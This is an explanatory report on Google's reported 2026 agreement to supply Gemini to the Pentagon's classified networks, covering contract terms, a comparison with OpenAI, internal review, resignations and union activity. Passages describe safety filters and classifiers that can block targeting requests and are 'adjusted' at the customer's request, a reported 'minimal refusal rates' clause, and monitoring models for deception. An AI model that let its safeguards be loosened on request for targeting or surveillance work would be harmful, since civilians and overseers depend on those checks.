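Suppose an intelligence analyst on an air-gapped secret network gives Gemini reports about twelve buildings and asks it to rank them as possible targets. There is no public evidence that anyone has used Gemini this way under the April agreement.

When the analyst sends the request, the only other people who can see it are colleagues with access to the work and whoever runs the system and its logs, all of them inside the network. Google's headquarters cannot see it. The analyst or a superior could decide not to send it. If the system keeps a log, military investigators could find the request later.

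The request then reaches the filters and the model, either of which may block it. This is the only point at which a safeguard built by Google could prevent the ranking. Google would learn of the block only if someone told the company or a cleared employee at the site noticed. If the department then asked for an adjustment, Google would learn that the department wanted help with targeting, but probably not which buildings were on the list. After the adjustment, the analyst could send the same request again and get an answer.

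Next, an officer receives the ranked list. The officer can reject it, as can a commander or a military lawyer who reviews the proposed strike. Google has no part in the decision. Its contract mentions target selection, but the reported limit applies only where appropriate human oversight and control are missing, and the Pentagon could say the officer supplied both. The value of the officer's review depends partly on how long it takes. Axios reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to adopt a "five-second rule" for AI weapons, because a person with less time than that may simply approve whatever the machine outputs.

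If a strike follows and kills civilians, the military can investigate, provided the logs survive and contain enough detail. Members of Congress with the right clearances could demand answers. Google might learn of the deaths from the Pentagon or journalists. It could then complain, seek new terms or decline to renew the contract, but it could not have stopped the strike.

Running the platform in a Google-run data centre would change who can see the logs and perhaps who notices a problem, but it would not give Google a right to refuse.

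### How OpenAI's terms compare

Turner argues that Google's limits are even weaker than OpenAI's. OpenAI has published part of its agreement, with its own commentary, in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The two agreements can therefore be compared, but the comparison relies on a leak for Google's terms and on excerpts that OpenAI chose itself.

| | Google, as reported | OpenAI, as published |
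|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | Any lawful government purpose | All lawful purposes |
| Domestic surveillance | "Should not" be used for mass surveillance without appropriate oversight | "Shall not" be intentionally used for surveillance of US persons, including with purchased personal data |
| Autonomous weapons | "Should not" be used without appropriate oversight, including for target selection | "Will not" independently direct weapons where law or department policy requires human control |
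| Safeguards | Google helps to adjust them on request | OpenAI keeps full discretion |
| Where the model runs | Classified networks, details unpublished | Cloud only, not on devices in the field |
| Company staff | No role reported | Cleared engineers and safety researchers take part |
| If the Pentagon breaks the terms | No remedy reported | OpenAI says it can terminate |

Turner has the stronger argument on surveillance. Bullock told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to contain some guarantee against certain kinds of mass domestic surveillance and that Google's did not. OpenAI also says the department confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, could not use the service without a new agreement. Nothing similar has become public about Google's deal.

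OpenAI's surveillance ban is still weaker than it looks. It opens with the words "consistent with applicable laws", which Tillipman thinks leaves the Pentagon to interpret the ban. It also covers only intentional surveillance. If an analyst asks about a foreign network and the answer includes details about Americans, the department could say that nobody intended to monitor them. Tillipman warns that unless surveillance is defined to include such foreseeable results, the exception for unintentional surveillance could nullify the ban.

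The larger difference may be how OpenAI runs its model. OpenAI says it operates the safety systems itself and can update its classifiers, programs that detect forbidden requests, to check whether the Pentagon is respecting the company's limits. In the target-ranking example, a classifier might flag the request and a cleared OpenAI employee might see the flag. Google has not described an equivalent. Tillipman thinks such technical control could be OpenAI's most meaningful protection, since it can act before the harm occurs, but she asks which contract term would take precedence if the safety system blocked something lawful. Sam Altman told staff he hoped good models would make the government willing to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them", which sounds as if OpenAI is relying more on the government's tolerance than on a firm contractual right.

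How much OpenAI conceded is also disputed. The documents released to The Intercept included an updated OpenAI contract that called for "minimal refusal rates", meaning a model that seldom declined military requests. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that OpenAI and the Pentagon called it a draft, and that OpenAI said it had rejected the language. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. None of the released documents was marked as a draft. If the clause had stayed in the contract, it would have been hard to reconcile with OpenAI's claim to full discretion over its safeguards.

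On autonomous weapons, the two companies' terms differ less than Turner's claim implies. OpenAI's language is binding in form, but it forbids only uses for which law or Pentagon policy already requires human control. If the department relaxed its policy, the limit might weaken too. OpenAI says this can't happen because its contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood when it signed, but Tillipman notes that nobody can check how that works without the full text. Google's clause is broader because it mentions target selection, but it isn't binding. Neither company's terms would clearly stop an analyst from asking for a ranked list of targets that an officer then reviews.

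Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Cambridge governance researcher who responded to Kirsch's June essay, called Google's agreement "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's on the available evidence. That looks right for surveillance and for control of safeguards. Bullock rightly cautions that unpublished parts of OpenAI's contract might undermine its assurances. OpenAI's terms may also have changed since 28 February, and Warren asked Hegseth whether the language was still the same on 1 May.

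OpenAI got its better surveillance clause after the first version of its deal drew heavy public criticism. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Altman approached the Pentagon about changes, and that by 3 March the two sides had agreed on new wording but not yet formally signed it. The department was therefore willing to change at least one term. OpenAI says it also asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company. It is not known whether the Pentagon offered them to Google, but if it did, Google's acceptance of "should not" is harder to defend.

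### Whether a supplier should have a veto

The Pentagon has a serious case against a veto. If Google could forbid lawful military operations, Sundar Pichai and a few other executives would hold power over national defence, though voters did not elect them and cannot remove them as they can a president or a member of Congress. The executives might use that power for commercial reasons as easily as for ethical ones. Altman accepted much of this argument when he told his employees, "You do not get to make operational decisions."

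A military also needs equipment it can rely on, and a commander who has planned an operation around a model cannot wait while the company's lawyers debate it. In the Anthropic case, government lawyers wrote that the department "is not required to tolerate the risk" of a supplier jeopardising critical systems during active operations, as quoted in AI News' *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026).

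Defenders of this view can add that law and policy still constrain the Pentagon even though Google has no veto. The Fourth Amendment and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act restrict surveillance regardless of the contract. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires rigorous testing of AI in autonomous weapons before deployment, and a separate instruction covers preventing and responding to civilian harm. Officials are accountable for breaches of these rules in ways that a software supplier is not.

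The weakness of the argument is that the law leaves gaps in the two areas Google's clause mentions. Warren points out that no law prohibits the department from using lethal autonomous weapons. Legal experts told Nolan that agencies can lawfully buy personal data from brokers and have AI combine it, which in practice can amount to mass surveillance of Americans. A use can therefore be lawful only because Congress has never dealt with it. In late April Congress was far from passing any limits on military AI, Axios reported.

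Military policy is a weaker restraint than law because the department can rewrite it. *Governance as a "Blocker"*, a legal commentary on the January memo, finds that the memo treats testing and contracting processes as obstacles, which a new Barrier Removal Board can waive. The commentary also says the "any lawful use" language moves responsibility for managing risk to the government. If suppliers are expected to give up their own checks and rely on the Pentagon's, the Pentagon should not be making its checks easier to skip.

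A supplier may also know about limits of its product that the customer does not. The anonymous DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan said that the company has not specifically trained or evaluated the general-purpose models it offers for surveillance or weapons. An AI company could exclude a task for the technical reason that its model performs it unreliably, just as an aircraft manufacturer can set a maximum load without claiming authority over foreign policy.

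A veto that let a company interrupt an operation would be dangerous, and the democratic argument against letting executives overrule commanders is strong. That argument has much less force against a limit written into the contract before the sale, because the Pentagon can read it, plan around it or buy from someone else. Anthropic had asked for two such limits. The department would still complain that private companies were making defence policy if every capable supplier insisted on the same terms.

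Someone other than Google could monitor the military's use of Gemini. Turner writes that he wants trained people inside the military to monitor the models, including for signs that a model is deceiving its users, and that he does not want Google's engineers to read what the military is doing. Inspectors or congressional committees with clearances could examine the logs for misuse by people. Tillipman likewise thinks Congress and the courts should settle these questions instead of leaving them to contracts. Such oversight would answer the worry that nobody independent can see what happens on a classified network, but Google would still depend on others to tell it whether the military's use of Gemini was consistent with Google's AI Principles.

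## How Google reviews military work, and what its critics say is missing

Google told Kirsch in October that it already checks public-sector contracts against its AI Principles and acceptable-use policies, and that staff can raise concerns. The statement, as EconoTimes relays it from the BBC, does not name the reviewing body. The public also doesn't know who sits on that body, whether it can stop a sale, or whether it reviewed the April agreement before Google signed. There are no published findings on any military contract, and there is no sign that anyone outside the company can overrule a finding.

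### How Google defended the agreement

Kent Walker told staff in a memo on 28 April, the day after the signing, that Google "proudly" works with the military. *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest* (Miller, 2026) reports that Walker traced such work back to Google's founding but did not directly confirm the contract. A spokesperson was more specific, telling Reuters, as quoted by Engadget, that providing API access to Google's commercial models, "with industry-standard practices and terms", was a responsible way to support national security. In a statement carried in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026), Google said it was proud to belong to a "broad consortium" of AI and cloud companies doing such work.

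In these remarks, Google presents military work as legitimate and normal. About 600 employees had just signed a letter against the agreement, but Google does not say in any of the remarks that reviewers had examined it and found it consistent with the AI Principles. The appeal to industry standards is also rather circular because, as Alex Turner points out, Google's own signature helped to make those terms standard.

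Critics often compare the agreement with a remark by Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive: "Nothing's changed about our principles." He made it in TIME's interview *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, published on 27 April 2025, exactly a year before Google signed, so he was defending the 2025 revision of the AI Principles, not the Pentagon agreement. He argued that the world had become much more dangerous, that nobody could take the victory of democratic values for granted, and that Google needed to work with governments.

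Hassabis had co-written the post that announced the revision, so the remark is hard to take literally. He may have meant that the underlying test was the same. Ten days after the revision, he said in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025) that "the benefits have to substantially outweigh the risks of harm" and that Google's values and intent had not changed.

Turner replies in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that a test applied case by case is not a principle, because a real principle commits a company before it is tempted to make an exception. That is too strong as a general rule, since hospital ethics boards regularly weigh benefits against harms.

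Those boards work because people other than the researcher do the weighing and must record their reasons. Google has not said who does the weighing in its case.

Whoever reviews the work also needs to know what the customer will do with the product. Turner asks how Google can compare benefits with harms when the contract allows any lawful purpose and nobody has to tell the company which ones the Pentagon chooses.

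### Where the review seems to have worked

Google has turned down military work under its own rules. Turner writes that the original AI Principles led the company to drop a bid for a $10 billion contract in 2018. More recently, it left a Pentagon drone-swarm contest, according to The Next Web. Turner gives Google credit and takes the withdrawal as a sign that it has an ethics review "with teeth", at least for some projects.

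This is the best public evidence that Google's governance isn't empty. It also suggests that the review is weak for agreements to supply general-purpose models. Reviewers can assess a drone-swarm contest before the company commits itself because its military use is obvious. A general-purpose model has many possible uses, and the troubling ones may come up years after the review is over.

Gradual change also makes the reviewer's job harder. The Next Web traces Google's Pentagon work from a share in a $9 billion cloud contract in December 2022, to a chatbot and then AI agents for unclassified work, and then to classified networks in April 2026. A reviewer who compares each contract with the previous one may see only a small change each time.

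### DeepMind's earlier attempts at independent oversight

The title of Kirsch's June essay, "Trust is not Governance", refers to a choice DeepMind's founders made after trying for several years to get something firmer.

According to Hassabis, whom Turner quotes in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, the 2014 agreement to sell DeepMind to Google ruled out military or intelligence use of DeepMind's technology. An independent ethics board was reportedly another condition of the sale. Kirsch wrote in a short timeline of DeepMind's governance that the board held one informal meeting in 2015 and that the plan was then effectively abandoned. The restriction on military and intelligence use was also hard to enforce, because the people best placed to hold Google to it were those who had sold DeepMind, and they now worked for Google.

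Hassabis then tried to move DeepMind into a separate legal structure under a semi-independent board. Sundar Pichai refused, and Hassabis settled for personal trust and a say in decisions. He explained the choice to his biographer, apparently Sebastian Mallaby. Fortune (2026) covered a joint event in London for Mallaby's new book, *The Infinity Machine*.

Hassabis had a reason for this besides having lost. He thought that in a crunch, such a board "probably wouldn't do the right thing". The OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in 2023 gives that some support. Turner answers that an executive at the table faces the same crunch with less transparency and worse incentives, since he owns company shares, has friends among his colleagues and sees the company as part of his identity.

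The order of events slightly supports Turner's view. Hassabis first wanted an independent structure, and came to prefer personal influence only after Pichai refused. His later view may be sincere, but personal influence was also the only option he had left. In the summer of 2026 he proposed a US standards body to test the most advanced AI models, so he evidently still sees a use for outside checks. That body would assess how dangerous models are, but would not review companies' military contracts.

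In 2018 Hassabis, Jeff Dean and DeepMind as an organisation also signed a public pledge not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. To Turner, the Pentagon agreement appears to break that pledge. A defender could say that permitting a use is different from supporting it, and Turner's reply is that "a blindfold does not absolve responsibility". The pledge has no procedure for settling the disagreement.

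### Turner's approaches to Dean and Hassabis

Turner gives the fullest account of an employee's attempt to change Google's course from inside. His initial aim, in January 2026, was to stop Google selling cloud services to US immigration agencies after federal officers had killed two people. In February he wrote to Dean, who had criticised the killings publicly. Dean suggested emailing Pichai, Hassabis and Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud. Turner did, and none replied.

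By the end of that month, the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic had led Turner to extend his campaign to military AI. He thought Google could withstand losing a hundred engineers but not losing Dean, so he set out to give Dean reasons and support for confronting Pichai. About 250 employees signed his petition to Dean within a day or two. On 9 March, Dean signed a court brief backing Anthropic, publicly taking a position while Google stayed silent.

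Turner used vacation days to write a 25-page proposal, had experts in military and surveillance law comment on it, and took it to lunch with Dean on 17 March. He suggested that Dean lead a new review body. Dean did not take up the idea, and Turner declines to describe the rest of the conversation.

On 1 April Turner messaged Hassabis directly, and Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal. Turner sent it to them, heard nothing, and reminded them a few days later. One of them then passed him to more junior colleagues, who seemed excited by the proposal but told him to expect an answer in months. Turner went back to the senior staff, pointed out that the Pentagon wanted its new contract language in place by 8 July, and offered to fly from San Francisco to London to answer questions. They did not reply. Google signed with the Pentagon 26 days after Turner's first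 message to Hassabis.

Parts of this are easy to check. The proposal is public, though in a generic version for any AI company, so it may differ from the text Hassabis received. Dean's support for Anthropic is on the court record, and The New York Times reported the petition. For the private exchanges, readers have only Turner's recollection, because the other people involved have not given their versions. His two accounts differ slightly. In the longer one he says Hassabis's staff never evaluated the proposal, but in the shorter one he mentions an initial review by junior staff. The safest reading is that nobody senior gave him an assessment. He acknowledges that there may have been a legitimate reason he never learned of.

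Turner guesses that Dean never threatened to resign, because a threat from someone so valuable should have won at least one binding term in the contract. But Turner also concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected his proposal. If so, Dean could have pushed hard without changing the contract, because Google may have had to choose between signing and refusing the deal. OpenAI won changes to its own contract, which suggests there was some room to negotiate. That supports Turner's guess but doesn't prove it.

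His criticism of the process is better supported. Hassabis, who ran the division, asked for an evaluation of a proposal about a deal still under negotiation, and the company signed the deal before the proposal's author had received an evaluation.

### What Turner proposed

Turner published the document as *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*. It has two rules about use. The first bars the company's AI from forming part of a system that selects and attacks targets unless a person exercises appropriate control over each attack. The framework defines "appropriate", which the April agreement is not known to do. An identifiable, accountable person must form an independent judgement about the target and the risk to civilians. A system that produces recommendations too quickly for anyone to assess them does not meet this definition, even if an officer approves every one.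 Missile defence and logistics remain allowed.

The other rule forbids using bulk data to profile people or give them risk scores unless investigators have already identified them for specific reasons. It covers data bought from brokers, which closes a gap in US surveillance law. A judge would have to approve the analysis of any individual who is in the United States, or who is a US citizen or permanent resident anywhere.

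Turner then ties each use to what the company can see:

- **The company's own cloud:** Google monitors use and can suspend the service, so work related to targeting or surveillance may run here if it meets the two rules.
- **Servers at the customer's site with a live connection:** the same work may run here, provided Google keeps its monitoring and its power to suspend.
- **Air-gapped networks:** only narrow models for jobs such as translation or maintenance may run here, with other abilities removed as far as possible and licences that expire after 12 months.

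In the earlier example, an analyst asks Gemini to rank twelve buildings as targets. On an air-gapped network, the analyst would have only a narrow model that was bad at the task. On a connected system, cleared Google staff could notice a pattern of such requests, and the company could suspend the service within 72 hours of finding reasonable grounds to suspect a breach.

The Pentagon had an obvious reason to refuse Turner's terms. He acknowledges that classified systems at this level must stay isolated from commercial cloud infrastructure. Unless a secure data centre run by cleared Google staff counted as Google's own cloud, his terms would have kept a general-purpose Gemini off those networks. Google would in effect have had to turn down the April agreement, as Anthropic had turned down its own.

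The oversight half of the proposal would require much less of the Pentagon. A seven-member body would review sensitive contracts before they were signed, normally within ten business days. At least four members would come from AI research and two from teams that sell to or serve the public sector, and the seventh would be a specialist in a field such as the law of war. Two or three would hold top-secret clearance. The body could not block a contract. If the chief executive went ahead with a contract that the body had found to break the rules, the override would be included in a yearly count that all AI staff could read. Anyone changing the body's structure would have to give those staff 30 days' notice and disclose the body's unresolved findings.

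Employees assigned to a government project would be able to ask whether it complied with the rules and get an answer within ten business days. If they were told that leadership had overruled the reviewers, the company could not require them to keep working on the project.

The design has weaknesses by Kirsch's standards. The chief scientist would appoint all seven members and could remove any of them with a written explanation. Most would be Google employees, with the same shares and friendships that Turner thinks compromise Hassabis. The yearly report would stay inside the company, and legal privilege would protect the deliberations, so Google could release them only when they helped its case in court. Turner made these compromises to get the plan past executives who did not want it. The plan would have made a quiet override harder, which is an improvement on what the public knows of Google's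 present system, but it would not have created an independent overseer.

### The change of leadership in August 2026

On 5 August Google announced that Hassabis was giving up day-to-day control of DeepMind. *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, which contains Pichai's and Hassabis's messages to staff, said Hassabis would become chair of the division and chief scientist of Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over as senior vice-president, reporting to Pichai. Dean left to start a company with his long-time colleague Sanjay Ghemawat.

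Neither Pichai nor Hassabis mentioned military work or the review of contracts, and there is no public sign that the review changed. Hassabis described his new job as strategic and advisory, though the title might suggest a supervisory role.

The change matters more for the personal trust that Hassabis had chosen over formal structures. Employees who had relied on his judgement, or on Dean's, now worked under someone who, as far as is publicly known, had made them no such assurances. According to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle*, some DeepMind employees also saw the change as a further loss of influence for a unit that had once been independent. A written mandate would have carried over to the new management automatically. Turner's proposal included a clause giving the head of the review body the chief scientist's powers if the chief scientist left.

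Treating either move as a protest would be a mistake. Google told Axios that the two were unconnected, and Google is a founding investor in Dean's new company. Turner added a note to his essay crediting Dean with honouring the 2018 pledge, but acknowledged that no public information links Dean's departure to the Pentagon agreement.

### Independence, transparency and accountability

On the public evidence, Google fails the test of independence that Kirsch set in his June essay. The company reviews its own contracts under principles it can rewrite, as it did in 2025. That judgement could be less harsh if the reviewers include an outside member or the Alphabet board has an undisclosed power, but Google mentioned no such safeguard when it answered the BBC, though it had every reason to. The Toda Peace Institute, a research organisation, wants legislators to go further than Turner and create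 independent review bodies with security clearance, which could check whether a supplier's safeguards work on classified networks.

Google does a little better on transparency, because its AI Principles are public and anyone can compare them with what it sells, but it has not published the contract, the review or the review's outcome. Secrecy rules excuse some of this, but Google could say who reviewed the agreement and whether they approved it without revealing anything about a military operation. The Toda Peace Institute asks for more, including public reports on which safeguards each government contract contains and which the supplier has waived.

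Accountability is the hardest of Kirsch's demands to judge. Google has channels for raising concerns, but Turner's experience is not a good test of them because he mostly wrote to executives directly. Staff may have used the official channels and received proper answers in private. But these channels only oblige Google to listen. No executive has publicly explained why the company signed after senior managers had told Turner it would not, and no known rule required an explanation.

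## What other Google staff said and did

Other Google employees had raised doubts like Kirsch's long before he resigned. In April 2026 several hundred of them warned Sundar Pichai that Google would be unable to know how the military used Gemini on a classified network. They also asked for a board, with employees among its members, to review military contracts. It is hard to tell how many of their colleagues agreed, because people who sign letters, join unions or resign are not a random sample of a workforce.

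### The April letter

The letter became public on 27 April, the day Google signed the agreement. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) quotes the signatories as saying that they work on AI and know that these systems "can centralize power" and "do make mistakes". According to Quartz's *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai* (2026), they came from DeepMind and Google's cloud business, and more than 18 held senior posts, some as high as vice-president.

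They wanted Google to refuse all classified work for the Pentagon and disclose its existing contracts with the department. They also asked for a permanent ethics board that included employees to assess future military deals. The last two demands are similar to the transparency and independent oversight that Kirsch called for in June, although such a board would be only partly independent.

The signatories feared that the military would use Gemini for lethal autonomous weapons, mass surveillance and other harmful purposes. Since Google could neither see nor stop such uses on a classified network, they wrote that refusal was "the only way to guarantee" that the company would not become associated with them.

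That argument works only if one requires a guarantee, and Google has no guarantee about its ordinary customers either. Someone willing to accept a small risk might allow classified work if independent inspectors could read the logs. Unlike the letter, Kirsch's later position allows for that possibility.

Reported signature counts vary, probably because people kept signing. Nolan reported close to 600 when news of the likely deal leaked, and Quartz reported more than 600. A week after the deal was signed, an anonymous DeepMind researcher told Nolan the total had reached about a thousand. Bloomberg attributed its count to the organisers, and no outlet is known to have checked the names.

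At least several hundred people objected strongly enough to sign a letter to their chief executive. Alphabet has well over 100,000 employees, so even a thousand signatures would be less than 1% of them, but most of those employees do not build AI. The same researcher also said that some colleagues did not know about the letter because there was no internal communication about the deal. However, Quartz reports that Google had told DeepMind staff in January to expect more agreements with the Pentagon.

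People who didn't sign may have disliked the deal and feared for their jobs, or they may have approved of it. Google told Gizmodo that its government work includes logistics, cybersecurity, translation and fleet maintenance (*DeepMind Workers Vote to Unionize Following Google's Pentagon AI Deal*), and a researcher who pictured those uses could reasonably have been comfortable with the deal. No known survey of Google staff shows how common each view was.

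### The union vote and the coming ballot

Staff in London were organising at the same time. In April, members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at DeepMind voted on whether to seek recognition, which would oblige Google to negotiate with the union. The union said 98% were in favour. On 5 May, the workers asked management to recognise the CWU and a second union, Unite, as their joint representatives.

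The 98% result is weak evidence of support for unionizing across DeepMind. Nolan (2026) reports in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* that only CWU members voted, not DeepMind employees in general. The union is not known to have published its membership there or the turnout. Recognition would cover about 1,000 people. If 100 of them were members and all voted, 98% would be about a tenth of the staff; if 600 were, it would be a clear majority. People who join a union usually want one, so a lopsided result was likely in either case.

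Some outlets, including Fortune and Gizmodo, reported in headlines that the workers had voted to unionise. Google replied, accurately, that "there has been no vote to unionize". Gizmodo, relying on The Guardian, reported that the vote took place while Google was still negotiating with the Pentagon. The 98% result therefore cannot show what workers thought of the terms that Google signed.

The workers want Google to stop the US and Israeli militaries from using its AI and to restore the weapons and surveillance pledge it dropped in 2025. They also want an independent ethics body and a right for individuals to refuse work on moral grounds. Gizmodo also reports a demand for stronger whistleblower protection, taken from a list published by the CWU's technology branch, United Tech and Allied Workers (UTAW). Kirsch's June essay overlaps with these demands on independent oversight and the union,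 but it does not go as far as asking for a ban on military use.

Google had ten working days to respond before the unions could begin a formal legal process. The unions waited until 12 November, after a series of meetings about voluntary recognition had failed, to apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that handles such disputes in Britain. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a report by WIRED, says they asked the committee to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. Google would have to respect the ballot's result.

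John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, told WIRED that management had handed the request to human resources staff, who treated it as an "administrative box-ticking exercise". Google said it had listened to employees on both sides and "acted in good faith from the outset". Holding meetings doesn't show that Google took the request seriously, but Chadfield has an interest in saying it didn't.

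A ballot would be better evidence than anything available so far, because people who oppose the union could vote too. It had not happened when Steinhorn (2026) wrote *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* on 1 December. She says 1,200 staff are covered and the union will win if more people vote yes than no. The organisers hope that over half will vote. If 620 people voted and 311 said yes, the union would win with the support of about a quarter of the office.

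Even a large majority for the union would not show what staff think of the Pentagon agreement. Two organisers told Steinhorn that much of the campaign began with concern about the Israeli military's use of DeepMind's technology in Gaza. One of them had joined out of concern that AI could strengthen authoritarian governments, including that of the United States. Others might vote for the union because they fear layoffs. A defeat would be just as hard to interpret, since some opponents of military work may dislike unions.

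Google has also agreed to let a different union, Prospect, recruit at its British offices, including King's Cross in London. Stan (2026) reports in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* that the agreement followed a new law giving unions the right to enter workplaces. The agreement is therefore weak evidence that the DeepMind campaign softened the company's attitude.

### Why Mayrhofer and Liguori left

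René Mayrhofer's resignation as director of Android security became public in June. His departure shows that anger about the agreement had reached a senior manager outside DeepMind. *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) takes its headline from Mayrhofer's words and reports that his decision to leave had become "unavoidable".

That is a judgement about the people in charge, and it is closer to Kirsch's April posts than to his June essay. If managers have lost their moral compass, one answer is to replace them, but by June Kirsch wanted outside checks regardless of who was in charge.

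Sofia Liguori first objected to Google's work with Israel, before the Pentagon agreement existed. She joined DeepMind in May 2023 and worked on using AI to run electricity grids more efficiently. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that she learned about Project Nimbus, Google's cloud contract with Israel, while on maternity leave. When she returned in August 2025, she wrote to her team to ask how they could work on AI for good without mentioning Nimbus. She came to call her own work "building the nice face of the devil".

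Google has said that Nimbus is not aimed at highly sensitive or classified military work involving weapons or intelligence. Liguori did not accept that defence, and by the time she resigned she objected to more than military contracts. In the resignation letter quoted by Biddle, she wrote that she no longer expected the company's technology to benefit society on balance, and that racing to deploy AI agents would be "a net evil". An independent review board could have resolved those objections only by stopping most of DeepMind's work.

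In October, Kirsch made a narrower argument about weak oversight and poor visibility. Someone can hold that view and still think armies should use AI. Better procedures might satisfy him, but Google would have to end the contracts to answer Liguori's objection, and even that might not be enough.

Their cases do overlap on control. According to Breese, the Nimbus contract barred Google and its partner Amazon from shutting down services in Israel or denying them to particular government bodies. Under such a term, even a good ethics review after the sale is of little use to the supplier. This supports Kirsch's concern about control with an example from a second military customer, although he is not known to have made the comparison.

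Liguori also told Breese that a senior manager refused to let her team discuss Nimbus at a meeting. She said that when she posted news articles about Nimbus on internal channels, Google deleted those containing the word "genocide" under a rule against "aggressive language". Breese's colleagues at openDemocracy saw the letter to Liguori's team, but the account of the deletions is Liguori's own. If that account is accurate, Google's channels for raising concerns did not reliably let staff discuss those concerns with each other.

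Of the other critics, the anonymous researcher who spoke to Nolan sounds most like Kirsch. The researcher feared that "the things I've pushed to improve" might harm people without enough oversight. The researcher said models such as Gemini are currently too slow and large to run on a weapon such as a drone, but was more worried about the precedent, because companies that get used to supplying general-purpose AI under these terms may find it hard to tighten the terms when the models are more capable. Alex Turner, who quit in the summer, objected that the terms placed no real restriction on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

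These people agreed that Google should not have signed the contract it did, but they disagreed on whether a better contract would have been acceptable. The size of the protest cannot show how many agreed with Kirsch on that.

### The clause against criticising Google

Many DeepMind employees in Britain had signed a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company that still applied after they left. The Washington Post reported on 3 November that staff were protesting against the clause. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) links the protest to the October resignations of two researchers over military work, after which colleagues checked their own contracts for the same clause. The two researchers were presumably Kirsch and Liguori.

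Dozens of employees joined an internal discussion of the clause, and some compared it to George Orwell's *1984*. In *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, Wilkins (2026) notes doubts about whether Google could legally enforce the clause. One employee told the Post that if it could not, "the reason is to basically intimidate people".

Under British law, an employer cannot use such a clause to stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, which is a report in the public interest about matters such as a crime, a danger to health and safety or a breach of a legal duty. Disclosures to journalists must meet further conditions. A claim that Google's governance is too weak does not obviously identify any of these wrongs, so Kirsch could not have counted on the law to protect him.

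Google told the Post that it did not plan to enforce the clause against people who had left and had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility". The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* reports that the company had begun removing the clause from new contracts without changing the old ones. According to Breese, an executive told the British staff that same week that Google would not enforce the clause against workers who criticised the company after leaving.

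This was a real concession, made about two weeks after Kirsch and Liguori spoke to the press. Liguori had told Breese that she was always prepared to be fired for her activism, but that the risk of "being sued by Google is different". A promise not to sue removes most of that fear. Amending the existing contracts would be more reassuring, because a later management could more easily go back on a statement to staff. The promise also does little for current staff who fear dismissal.

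One former DeepMind engineer says that this happened in October 2025. The engineer had helped to organise a petition, signed by several hundred colleagues, asking Google to restore its ban on weapons and surveillance work, and had distributed flyers about Google's services to the Israeli military. Foxglove's *Google facing court for retaliation against Gaza whistleblower* (2026) describes the resulting claim for unfair dismissal, discrimination on grounds of belief and mistreatment of a whistleblower. Foxglove is a campaign group that supports the engineer, and its account gives only the engineer's side. Whatever the tribunal decides, colleagues who heard about the case, or who remembered the dismissals over Nimbus in 2024, had some reason to be careful.

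Fear of dismissal or a lawsuit probably reduced the number of named critics, so counting them likely understates how many people objected. But some staff may have stayed silent because they approved of the deal or had no interest in it, so the silence doesn't show that a majority agreed with Kirsch.

The limits also affect who speaks, because someone with savings, another job in prospect or very strong convictions can more easily risk speaking than someone whose visa depends on the job. Named critics may therefore be angrier or more secure than colleagues who privately agree with them. Some of those colleagues speak anonymously, but readers cannot tell whether two articles cite the same unnamed researcher.

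If Kirsch's contract contained the clause, he took a legal risk by speaking to the BBC before Google publicly promised not to enforce it. The clause may partly explain why he published no resignation letter, but it is a weaker explanation for his silence since early November, when Google said it would not sue.

### What the protest changed

The 2026 protests did not stop the agreement, and Google is not known to have changed any of its terms in response. A similar campaign in 2018 had ended Google's work on Project Maven. IBTimes UK reports that roughly 4,000 people signed the Maven petition.

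| | Project Maven, 2018 | Pentagon agreement, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures | Roughly 4,000 | Close to 600 at first, about 1,000 a week after the signing |
| When staff objected | Google was already doing the work | Letter became public on the day Google signed |
| Resignations | Several | Four named people by October |
| Likely cost of refusing | Mainly lost defence business | Possible exclusion from defence work, as with Anthropic |
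| Outcome | Google let the contract lapse and adopted its AI Principles | Agreement still in force |

Google was a much smaller company in 2018, so the gap in support is wider as a share of staff than in absolute numbers. Laura Nolan blamed layoffs and closed mailing lists for weakening staff. She also told Fortune that companies want to move money into AI and think it may even be able to replace engineers. If they are right, they will worry less about engineers threatening to leave.

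But Google staff can still organise on the same scale as before. In July 2026 more than 4,500 of them signed a petition for protection against layoffs, according to TechSpot's *Over 4,500 Google workers demand layoff protections*. Closed mailing lists are therefore unlikely to be the only reason for the smaller response to the Pentagon agreement. Losing a job is a more immediate worry than military use of AI, and asking for job security is probably safer than accusing the company of helping to build weapons. The April letter also had little time to spread before Google signed the agreement.

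Another DeepMind researcher told Nolan that staff leverage had never been very direct, and came from pointing out a problem and making "the cost to continue these controversial projects high enough" that they were not worth it. If so, the result depends on both how much trouble staff can cause and what the company would lose by stopping. In 2018 Google could give up Maven without much fear of retaliation. By April 2026 it had seen the Pentagon shut Anthropic out of defence work, so 4,000 signatures might not have been enough this time.

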